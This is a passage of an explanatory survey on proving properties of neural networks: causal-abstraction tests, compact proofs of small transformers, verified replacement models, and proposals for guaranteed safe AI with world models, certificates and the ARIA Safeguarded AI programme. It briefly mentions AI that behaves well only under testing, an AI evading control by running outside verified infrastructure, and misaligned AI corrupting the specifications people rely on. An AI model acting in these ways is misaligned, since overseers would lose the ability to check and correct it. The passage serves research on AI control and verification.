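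The competition's sentence classifiers have a similar limitation. One is meant to recognise when somebody asks whether they are talking to a machine. Its creators generated many rewordings of each question, used a language model to turn each rewording into a list of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing the results. The property to be proved is that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. But a rewording they didn't generate may fall outside the box, and some points inside it may not correspond to any sentence. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers.

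Nobody knows how to write a formula that is true of all harmless answers and no others. Whether an answer is harmful depends on what it means, who reads it and what they do with it. Instructions for handling a poison may protect one reader and help another hurt somebody. Similarity to a harmless answer doesn't help to define harmlessness either, because adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning.

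Some narrower requirements are easy to state, such as that a chatbot never prints a particular password. Developers could also train a second network to score answers for harm, and try to prove that the chatbot never produces an answer with a high score. But the scoring network would then be part of the specification, and the proof would not rule out harmful answers that this network failed to recognise. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) pursues bounds on probabilities, which may be more achievable than absolute guarantees. Somebody still has to decide which answers count as unsafe before anyone can bound their probability.

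## Small transformers: proving which algorithm a trained network runs

The ACAS Xu proofs established facts about the networks' outputs, but not about how the networks computed them. seL4's programmers designed its abstractions before anyone verified it, but nobody designs the abstractions in a trained network. Researchers have to study the network's internals to find abstractions it might use, then test whether it does use them. This work is called mechanistic interpretability.

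### Swapping one part of a calculation

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain their test with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Suppose the network adds x and y first, as a person might, holds the sum in a group of units, L, and then adds z. To test this hypothesis, one runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and records the values in L. One then runs it on (1, 2, 3) but overwrites L with the recorded values, a swap called an interchange intervention. If the hypothesis is right, the network should output (4 + 5) + 3 = 12 instead of 6.

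A single swap is weak evidence, because if L held y + z instead, the prediction would be 1 + (5 + 6), which is also 12. Using the values recorded from (4, 5, 7) separates the two hypotheses, since the first still predicts 12 and the second predicts 13. Single-digit numbers give 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs of inputs, and a correct hypothesis has to predict the result of every swap.

The swap shows that the network uses what L holds. Probing, an older method, doesn't show this. It trains a small program to read a quantity such as x + y from the units, and the program may succeed even on units that have no effect on the output.

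Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give the general definition. Let τ map each state of the network to values of the algorithm's variables, and let ω map each change to the network to a change to the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every input and every change i that ω covers,

τ(state of the network after i) = state of the algorithm after ω(i).

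In the simplest version, each of the algorithm's variables has its own group of units, and τ ignores the remaining units. The map τ plays the same role as the abstraction function in the refinement proof of the password check, but causal abstraction must also hold in states that no ordinary run produces, such as L holding 9 when the input is (1, 2, 3).

Real networks rarely pass every swap, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, measured it on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, after training it to add three numbers x, y and z, each from 1 to 10, without mistakes. The network kept the three numbers separate up to layer 4 and held only their total by layer 11. In between,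 no partial sum fitted all the inputs, but x + y fitted better than the others, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to z while it processes y.

One hypothesis, that part of the layer's state holds the complete sum, scored perfectly at every layer. This is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because that part was large enough to carry everything about the input that affects the output. Replacing it with the same part from another input therefore produced the other input's answer, whatever the network was doing. Pîslar and colleagues therefore combined several hypotheses, so that the network could use different partial sums for different inputs and some inputs could go unexplained. Combinations that explained more inputs were less accurate.

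### A proof that uses the network's algorithm

Interchange intervention accuracy is usually a test result from a sample of swaps. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used an account of a network's algorithm to prove a theorem. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. For each network they wanted a number b, as high as possible, such that

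the network answers correctly on at least a fraction b of all inputs.

There are 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough to run the networks on every one. On average, the networks are right 99.92% of the time. But each additional number in the input would multiply the work of this brute-force check by more than 64.

Each network has a single attention head, which gives every number in the input a weight and passes on a weighted average of what it has stored about them. Gross and colleagues found that the weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time a number goes up by one, and that the head copies the numbers with the most weight to the output. So even for the input 50, 49, 49, 49, the 50 gets slightly more weight than the three 49s together.

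Because the head computes a weighted average, correct answers on simple inputs guarantee correct answers on more complicated ones. For example, the network must be right on the input 50, 7, 20, 31 if it is right on every input in two simpler sets. Inputs in both sets end in 31 and have 50 as their largest number. The other numbers are all 7 in the first set and all 20 in the second. A proof therefore needs to consider only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. This takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, but the proved accuracy falls to 95.3%, partly because the proof assumes the least favourable order of the numbers.

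Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Most of them save further work by approximating parts of the network. For example, the head's scores for pairs of numbers form a 64 × 64 table, and a single pattern, which rises with the size of the number, is about 620 times as strong as anything else in it. These are some of the average results:

| Strategy | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
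| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| At most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Avoiding a check of every triple | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for combining bounds | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Crude approximation of the path around the attention head | 2^21 | 0.0003% |

All of these bounds are true, since a network that is 99.92% accurate is also at least 35% accurate. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds. Among proofs of the same kind, bounds tended to be tighter for networks whose attention scores fitted the single pattern more closely.

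The theorem does not mention the algorithm, but the algorithm makes a short proof possible, as the invariant did for the password check. A short proof with a high bound is evidence that the researchers have understood the network, because a wrong account of how it works would be unlikely to shorten the proof so much. But average accuracy is a weak safety guarantee, since a bound of 95.3% would permit mistakes on nearly 800,000 inputs.

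### Why small errors add up

No simple algorithm describes a trained network exactly, and the part left unexplained looks like noise. Suppose 10,000 unexplained terms, each between −0.01 and 0.01, are added to one output. If their signs are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total will usually be no more than about 1. A proof that can't show they cancel has to allow for a total as large as 100. If the correct answer scores 10 higher than the next-best answer, the network is right in practice but the proof fails.

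Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they approximated the attention scores, which the network computes by multiplying several matrices (tables of weights). Approximating the product of the matrices left only a small error. Approximating each matrix separately, and assuming that the errors combined in the worst way, gave an error bound orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee worthless. Multiplying the matrices first would prevent this, but the shortest proofs are meant to avoid that computation.

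A better understanding of the network sometimes leads to a stronger proof. Suppose an output is the sum of two parts that both depend on y. When y is 0 the parts are 10 and 0, and when y is 1 they are 0 and 10. The sum is always 10, but a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately can guarantee only that it is at least 0. A proof that first moves everything depending on y into one part can guarantee 10. This regrouping is the trick in the table, and it raised the proved accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

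In deeper networks, errors also grow from layer to layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) bounds them as follows. Let e be the error bound before a layer, K the most by which the layer can stretch a difference, and d the new error from approximating the layer. The bound afterwards is

K × e + d.

If K is 3 in every layer, ten layers multiply an initial error by 3^10 = 59,049. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors mostly cancel in practice. They suggest that researchers may have to settle for heuristic guarantees about typical errors, which would be useful but would not rule out the worst case.

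Later work has extended the method to other kinds of layer. The largest-number networks had only attention, while most transformers also have layers of ordinary units like those in ACAS Xu. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied such a layer in transformers that add numbers modulo 59, as on a clock with 59 hours. Earlier researchers had worked out what this layer does only by running it on every input. Yip and colleagues discovered that each unit in effect calculates the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, so together the units approximate an integral. Mathematicians know how to bound the error of such approximations, which let Yip and colleagues find a useful bound on the layer's output without trying every pair of numbers.

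In all these cases, each kind of network and task needed a new proof. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes a general method that starts from a crosscoder, a second network that describes the states of many layers with one shared list of features. The researchers applied it to a story-writing language model with 33 million parameters. The method gave a meaningful bound within a single layer of ordinary units, but its bound for the whole model was too loose to guarantee anything.

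Much of the error arises because several features act on the same unit at once. On average, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total. Penalising such overlaps while training the crosscoder raised this share to 80%, but made its description of the model's states about 20% less accurate.

### When several algorithms fit

Even a perfect match doesn't show that the network runs one particular algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits, which are parts of the network that still compute XOR after everything else is removed. On average, there were 536 consistent ways to label a circuit's units as logic gates. They also started from two different algorithms for XOR and searched for ways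 to match them to the network's units. Both algorithms passed every swap, and there were 159 such matches in all.

For example, suppose a unit's value is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when only one is 1, and 1 when both are. The unit computes OR if we count 0.4 as "true" and AND if we count it as "false". The unit's values don't determine which reading is right, and both pass if we can label the later units to match. Spare units allow more readings, because different parts of the network can do the same job.

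When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that large language models may be different, but think anyone who believes they are should show why the problem would disappear.

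How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants a guarantee about outputs can use any explanation that leads to a valid proof, just as one program can refine many specifications. But an auditor may want to know how a network will behave on untested inputs, and explanations that fit the tested inputs equally well may predict different behavior on the others.

In these experiments, selecting for simplicity still left more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all the network's states and to justify leaving out any component. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead automates the search for circuits, with guarantees that hold across continuous ranges of inputs.

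Compact proofs can also help decide between explanations. Two groups had published rival accounts of networks that learn to combine permutations (reorderings of a set of objects). In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) wrote programs that take a network and a proposed explanation and calculate a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound is valid even if the explanation is wrong, so a bad explanation can only weaken it.

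Using the earlier explanations alone, Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound with less computation than brute force needs. For permutations of five objects, they used their own explanation, which draws on both, to prove an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, in a third of the time that brute force needs. The remaining networks may work differently, or the explanation may be missing something.

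### When any algorithm fits

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit how complicated the map from network states to variables can be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly mild conditions, an unrestricted map can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs it. It must be possible to list all the inputs, and the network must be big enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order. No two inputs may leave a layer in the same state, and for every possible output, some state of the layer must produce it.

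The addition network shows why. Each input puts a layer in a distinct state, so the map can work as a lookup table. It can match the state for (1, 2, 3) to the values x + y = 3 and z = 3, even if the network never adds x to y. After a swap, the map must turn the values x + y = 9 and z = 3 back into a network state, and the network must then output 12. Some state produces 12, so the map can return that one. The network then passes the test even though the lookup table did the addition.

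Sutter and colleagues showed that this also happens in practice. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear. With a second neural network as the map, the algorithm matched the language models perfectly even when they had random weights and could not do the task.

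A refinement proof does not have this problem, because it shows only that the program's visible behaviour meets the specification, and that follows however strange the abstraction function is. In interpretability, the map is part of the conclusion, because it specifies where the network stores x + y.

Researchers therefore restrict the map. The strictest rule assigns each variable its own units, but single units often respond to many unrelated things. A common compromise is to allow a rotation, so a variable can correspond to a direction in the space of the layer's states. A rotation cannot encode an arbitrary lookup table. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only rotations, the match for the largest model they tested, with 410 million parameters, was nearly perfect only after full training, and it improved roughly in step with the model's performance.

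The usual defence of this rule is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store concepts as directions. Many methods that rely on it work well, but researchers have found concepts that networks store in other ways. Sutter and colleagues think their results intuitively favour the hypothesis in this case, but admit they cannot justify the intuition formally. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so even they may add something the network hasn't learned.

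Another safeguard is to test the map on new cases. When the researchers trained the flexible map on some names and tested it on others, it failed, as a lookup table would. Requiring maps to pass this test seems sensible whatever one thinks about directions. But it wouldn't catch every bad map, since flexible maps often succeeded on unseen inputs when the names were familiar.

Compact proofs discourage lookup tables differently, by taking into account how long they take to check. Checking a table with an entry for every input would take about as long as running the network on every input, so the table would offer no advantage over brute force.

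### Stand-ins for language models

Researchers who study larger language models often train a more readable network to stand in for part of the model. This replacement describes the model's state at one layer as a short list of active features, each with a label in plain English. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives an example in which replacing a word in a request with a synonym changes the subject of the strongest features from cultivating a pathogen to workplace culture. An auditor relying on the labels would stop the original request and allow the reworded one.

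The tests covered replacements for five models, the largest with about two billion parameters. They measured how much the 20 strongest features overlapped before and after a change of wording, on a scale from 0 (none in common) to 1 (all the same). For one type of replacement for GPT-2, changing a single word reduced the overlap to 0.27 in the worst layer. The replacement may not explain the whole drop, because such changes also altered the model's own next-word prediction 21% of the time.

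Ladner and Althoff then used neural-network verifiers to prove how closely a replacement follows the original. Write M(h) for what the model computes from a state h at some layer, and R(h) for what the replacement computes. They looked for the smallest δ for which they could prove that

for every state h in a region around the sentence, no entry of M(h) − R(h) is larger than δ in size.

For a replacement at layer 1 of GPT-2, they proved this with δ below 1, which is comparable to the changes that rewording causes in the model itself. The gap grew in later layers until, in their judgement, the features meant little. The verifier's tendency to overestimate does not explain this, because direct searches also found growing differences. Training a replacement with verification in mind reduced the proved gap at layer 6 by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features could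 be proved to survive a rewording.

A small δ shows that the replacement is a good copy of one layer, but not which algorithm the whole model runs. The proofs also start from a region of states at each layer rather than from the sentence. Ladner and Althoff built these regions from states they had already collected, because verifiers cannot yet follow every possible rewording through all of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The proofs don't cover a rewording that leads to a state outside the region.

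## Guaranteed safe AI: proofs about systems acting in the physical world

The proofs about ACAS Xu cover a network's advice, but not what happens to the aircraft that follow it. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose proving limits on the effects that powerful AI systems have on the world, even when the systems are more intelligent than people. They think testing can't provide enough confidence, because testers may miss a failure and an AI system might behave well only during the tests.

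### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A guaranteed safe AI system comes with three things. The world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate, which is checkable evidence that the system meets the specification in the world model.

In the formal definition, a policy π chooses the AI's actions based on what the AI has observed so far. For each state of the world and each action, the model m gives a set of probability distributions over what may happen next. The specification ψ turns π and m into a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of an accident, and the verifier calculates a range for that number. The system passes if the range is acceptable, for instance if it lies entirely below one in a million.

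Suppose a household robot is rolling back to its dock, which is 10 metres from a staircase. It starts 7 metres from the stairs. The floor is slippery, so each move takes the robot one metre towards the dock with probability 2/3 and one metre towards the stairs with probability 1/3. Let d be its distance from the stairs in metres, and let

V(d) = 1/2^d.

A move towards the dock halves V and a move towards the stairs doubles it, so the average value after a move is

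(2/3)(V/2) + (1/3)(2V) = V.

V therefore never rises on average. It is never negative and it equals 1 at the stairs, so the probability of ever reaching the stairs can't be greater than V's starting value, 1/2^7, or about 0.8%. The exact probability is 0.7%. Mathematicians call a quantity like V a supermartingale. Finding one for a complicated system can be hard, but checking one is much easier, which makes it a good certificate.

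If the robot slips with probability 0.4, its real risk of reaching the stairs is about 4%. The proof is still correct, but it relies on a wrong model. The definition uses a set of distributions to allow for this kind of error. If the designers know only that the probability of slipping is at most 0.4, they can use 1/1.5^d instead, which never rises on average for any probability in that range. The guaranteed bound is then 5.9%, which is weaker but holds even if some parts of the floor are more slippery than others.

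Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people in the same way. Nobody can write an accurate and readable model of human behaviour, but a model can allow a person to do anything within some set, and the proof must then cover every action in that set. The people who verified seL4 treated user programs this way, allowing them to make any change to the memory they could access.

### Grades of assurance

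The paper grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Component | Bottom level | An intermediate level | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
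| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 5: automated tests guided by the AI's internal states | 10: a sound bound on the probability of failure, with a proof people can read |

A trained simulator that nobody can interpret is only a level 1 world model. At level 4, engineers would prove that their model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. One system can use models at different levels, such as a rigorous model of its sensors and a much weaker model of the people around it.

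Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, a search that stops after a limited time still gives a bound on how much it left uncovered. Level 9 provides a sound bound on the probability of failure, and includes ordinary formal proofs. Most of the lower levels are kinds of testing.

The specification is harder to improve with more computing power. An appendix to the paper proposes a definition of harm. Each outcome gets a score from 0 to 1, and a default score represents what is normal in the situation. An action harms somebody if it causes an outcome below the default when another action would have led to a better one. Suppose a medical AI chooses a drug that leaves a patient at 0.4, when another drug would have left the patient at 0.8. The AI has harmed the patient if the default is 0.6, but not if it is 0.3. So the theorem depends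 on a default score that somebody has to choose, and people may well disagree about it. According to the paper, this definition would also be difficult to use in a complex world model.

### A DNA synthesiser that refuses dangerous orders

DNA synthesisers make DNA to order, and one of the paper's examples is a system that decides which orders to accept. The easiest version of this has a list F of forbidden sequences. The theorem would be

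for every order w, if the machine makes w, then no sequence in F occurs in w.

The software part resembles the password check. A program compares each stretch of the order with the list, and the invariant is that no stretch checked so far matches. The world model can be small, but it has to cover the hardware, since a correct program is useless if somebody can bypass it and control the chemistry directly. Dalrymple and colleagues include building machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the tasks that need no complex specification.

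The full example is much more ambitious. The system must reject any sequence that someone could use to make a pathogen or a toxic substance, and accept those that could benefit people. Without the second requirement, a machine that refused every order would pass. The world model must also describe how molecular structures cause disease, and the AI must show that the risk from each sequence stays below a conservative limit.

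The two versions differ most over a dangerous sequence that nobody has seen before. The first theorem permits it because it isn't on the list, while the second forbids it only if the model correctly predicts its effects in the human body. The paper acknowledges that even perfect physics wouldn't settle this, because whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells. A cautious system can refuse whenever it is unsure, but it would then turn away useful research.

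### Bounding a superintelligence with proofs

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had already made the stronger claim that proof is the only way to be sure of controlling an AI more intelligent than people. They argue that however intelligent the AI is, "it can't do what's provably impossible". It also can't prove a false theorem, and a small program can check its proofs.

Tegmark and Omohundro build on proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in his 1998 thesis. A supplier sends a program with a proof that it obeys certain rules, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. They would extend this to physical devices through "provable contracts", secure hardware that checks whether an action meets a formal specification before allowing it. They describe terrorists who use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make its DNA,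 and spread it with drones. Under their proposal, the design software, computer chips, DNA synthesiser and drones would each run only with a proof of safety. Devices would also erase their cryptographic keys if they detected tampering, although this gives attackers an easy way to disable them.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that anything less than proof is unsafe. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They conclude from this, and from the fact that computers have finitely many states, that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find.

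This is right in principle for a finite machine with a complete description, since one could prove any true safety property by checking every state. But a gigabyte of memory has 2^8,000,000,000 possible states, and the shortest proof may be too long for anyone to find, so failing to find one doesn't show that the machine is unsafe. The more serious difficulty is that "provably impossible" means impossible in the model. In ordinary models of memory, reading one row can't change another, but a Rowhammer attack does this on real hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, accept that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the hardware. They propose proving the basic components correct from physics, which requires a better physical model.

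### Proving the AI or checking what it produces

There are several things one could try to prove, and they differ greatly in difficulty.

Proving that the AI itself behaves safely on every input is far beyond current verifiers if the AI is a large neural network. Tegmark and Omohundro don't propose this, because they consider language models too messy to verify.

One could instead replace the network with an ordinary program. Tegmark and Omohundro think neural networks are valuable because they learn well, but have no special advantage once trained. An AI could extract the algorithm a network has learned, rewrite it as ordinary code and prove the code correct. So far, researchers have understood networks well enough for useful proofs only on small tasks, such as finding the largest of four numbers. AI systems have made much faster progress at writing and verifying ordinary programs, but nobody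 knows whether such a program could do everything a language model does.

Alternatively, one could leave the AI unproved and check each output, as seL4's developers do with their compiler. An untrusted AI could submit a plan with a certificate, and a small trusted checker would reject the plan if the certificate failed. One would then prove that any plan the checker accepts meets the specification in the world model, whatever the AI's objective. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition allows this because it doesn't depend on how the AI was built or whether anyone can interpret it.

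This avoids proofs about billions of weights but still requires a world model. Checking a plan for running a power grid, for example, means predicting what the grid will do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest making the prediction easier by approving the AI for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues. They also recommend monitoring whether events match the world model and switching to a simpler backup system if they don't. The backup may need a proof too, because switching a system off is not always safe, as with the controller of a moving car.

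A checker also protects only the devices that use it. In later discussion, Omohundro acknowledged that an AI hiding outside the verified infrastructure could be a huge problem. His designs for lasting safety require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he thinks the period before it exists is the most dangerous.

### Can anyone write the world model?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of these proposals, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that nobody can gather precise enough data about the starting state of the world. He also argues that no deployed physical system has ever had the kind of guarantee they call for.

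Omohundro replied that physicists do have the rules. The Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together cover everything in ordinary experience. Engineers build simpler models of fluids, materials and circuits on top of these theories, and researchers have begun to write some of these models in Lean.

Other critics answered that the layers don't fit together as neatly as this suggests. Someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze could not, in practice, work out how it freezes under high pressure. Engineers choose their approximations partly by measuring, and they build in large safety margins to cover the errors. The objection seems fair, because even if the laws are complete, a formal proof needs a known limit on the error at every layer, and nobody has one for most materials, let alone living things.

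A related worry is that the laws of physics assumed in a proof may later be revised. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that a safety proof would still be relevant after the next revision. Dalrymple and colleagues have a good answer, which is that current theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions and the specification can require the system to stay within them.

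Dickson's point about data is harder to answer. Suppose that in some chaotic system errors double every day. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only ten days, because 2^10 is 1,024. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model should include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy proved safe for n steps is really safe with probability at least

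(1 − ε)^n.

For a thousand steps, this is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but 37% if ε is one in a thousand. Somebody still has to estimate ε, and past experience may be a poor guide because, as the paper says, powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations.

The paper also argues that many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, which would require accurate models of the world. So if AI can be dangerous in this way, good enough models must be possible. But a model good enough for an attack may not be good enough for a safety proof. The AI needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, while the proof has to cover everything that might go wrong. Humans may also be unable to read or audit the AI's model.

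Omohundro agrees that engineers rarely use formal methods, but attributes this to the labour involved, which he says AI will soon do. He also points out that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, so nobody needs to verify arbitrary ones. The AI-written proofs about xv6 and the 123 libraries suggest he was right about the labour, at least for software. Dalrymple and colleagues cite civil engineering as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory helped to bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. But engineers know that rate from observing many bridges, and nobody was intelligently searching for ways to make those bridges collapse.

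Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whom Dalrymple and colleagues thank for feedback on their paper, argues that their proposal moves the difficulty into the world model without removing it. In the robot example, proving the 0.8% bound took a line of arithmetic, but whether the bound held for the real robot depended on how slippery the floor was. Smith and Fetzer made much the same argument about programs in the 1980s. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that writing them down in a world model at least lets regulators and the public challenge them. This is true, and the seL4 project's list of assumptions has been useful for the same reason. But seL4's list is short, whereas one that covered human biology or the economy would be enormous. Most of the errors in it would probably be omissions, which are the hardest kind to notice.

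Better provers make this more important, as Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the paper, conceded in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, Ammann writes, trust comes to depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people then have to audit carefully.

Even in a world made only of software, it is hard to prove that a program does no harm to other systems. For example, it might send somebody else's database a series of ordinary requests that together trigger an unknown bug. To rule this out, the proof would need a model of every system the program might contact. Protecting the database is much easier, because one can prove that it handles every possible request correctly. Omohundro has since said that he is focusing on this second kind of proof, to make software, cryptography and hardware withstand attacks by AI. This aim is more modest than proving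 an advanced AI safe, and much more plausible.

### An impossibility theorem

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, proved that no AI system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. The result depends heavily on how they define these words:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It may always answer "don't know".
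- People trust a system if they assume that it is safe.
- A system is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if, for every problem that a human can provably solve, it has at least some chance of finding a solution.

The proof adapts Turing's argument about halting. Let A be an AI that judges whether programs always stop, and consider this program, G:

```
G:
    if A(G) == "always stops":
        loop forever
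    else:
        stop
```

If A answers that G always stops, G loops forever and the answer is false. So if A is safe, it never gives this answer, and G stops. Anyone who trusts A can use this reasoning to prove that G stops, but A can never give that answer. A human can therefore solve a problem that A cannot, so A is not an AGI. This version assumes that A always gives an answer and gives the same one each time. The full proof removes these assumptions. Panigrahy and Sharan also prove similar results for planning and for finding paths through networks.

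The theorem is correct, but it has little bearing on guaranteed safe AI. It uses "safe" to mean truthful, so it isn't about physical harm. A single exception disqualifies a system as an AGI, and the exception is a program, G, built from the system's own code to contradict it. A different verifier could prove that G stops. People have the same kind of limitation, since nobody can truthfully answer yes to the question "Will you answer no to this question?"

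The result is even weaker for systems with limited time. If A must answer within an hour, anyone can run G for slightly longer than an hour and watch it stop, without trusting A. G shows only that some questions take longer to answer than the time A is allowed.

A verifier also doesn't need to judge every program. Hardware that accepts only proof-carrying code would reject G, with no practical loss. A DNA synthesiser can likewise refuse some harmless orders and still be safe. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that practical systems can rely on looser definitions. The 2024 proposal doesn't need the kind of verifier their theorem rules out, one that never errs and never has to abstain where a person could find the answer.

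### The Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to put the proposal into practice since 2024 through a £59 million programme, with Dalrymple as the programme's first director. Innovate UK's *Safeguarded AI* describes the original goal as a "gatekeeper", an AI that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. It was meant to provide guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. One part of the programme would develop the mathematics and tools, another would train AI to use them, and a third would apply them. In April 2025, nine teams received funding to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

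The programme has since changed its plans twice, both times because AI improved faster than its directors expected. In November 2025 it cancelled the plan to give £18 million to a non-profit to develop the necessary machine learning, and put the money into the tools instead. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models would soon have many of the required abilities anyway.

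The programme then cancelled its second round of physical applications and moved its main focus to cybersecurity. It had hoped to show that a restricted, guaranteed service was a much safer way to offer powerful AI than a general chatbot. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, this plan depended on the possibility that companies would not make high-risk AI openly available, but they did. Ammann, who took over as director, also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to powerful AI, which is close to Omohundro's narrower goal.

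The programme has so far produced mainly groundwork and has yet to deliver the promised demonstrations in critical domains. It has funded many teams to develop mathematical languages for world models, specifications and certificates. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists several of these projects as closed and others as active. One active project, at the University of Birmingham, studies supermartingale certificates like the one for the robot. A team working on medicine supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built a library of mathematical models.

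By December 2026 ARIA had committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, on systems ranging from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Under its call for proposals, teams must state their assumptions and the attacks they mean to prevent, and ARIA has a separate team attack each verified system. An earlier American military programme used seL4 and other verified components in real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, and Ammann reports that they held up under sustained attack.

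Ammann hopes to return to power grids, medical devices and other physical systems as the tools improve, but the programme is due to end in 2027. The programme's approach assumes that people can use AI to write proofs without trusting it blindly. One open question Ammann lists is how much AI can help if it turns out to be unreliable or misaligned, because people will also want its help with the models and specifications, where no proof checker can catch its mistakes.
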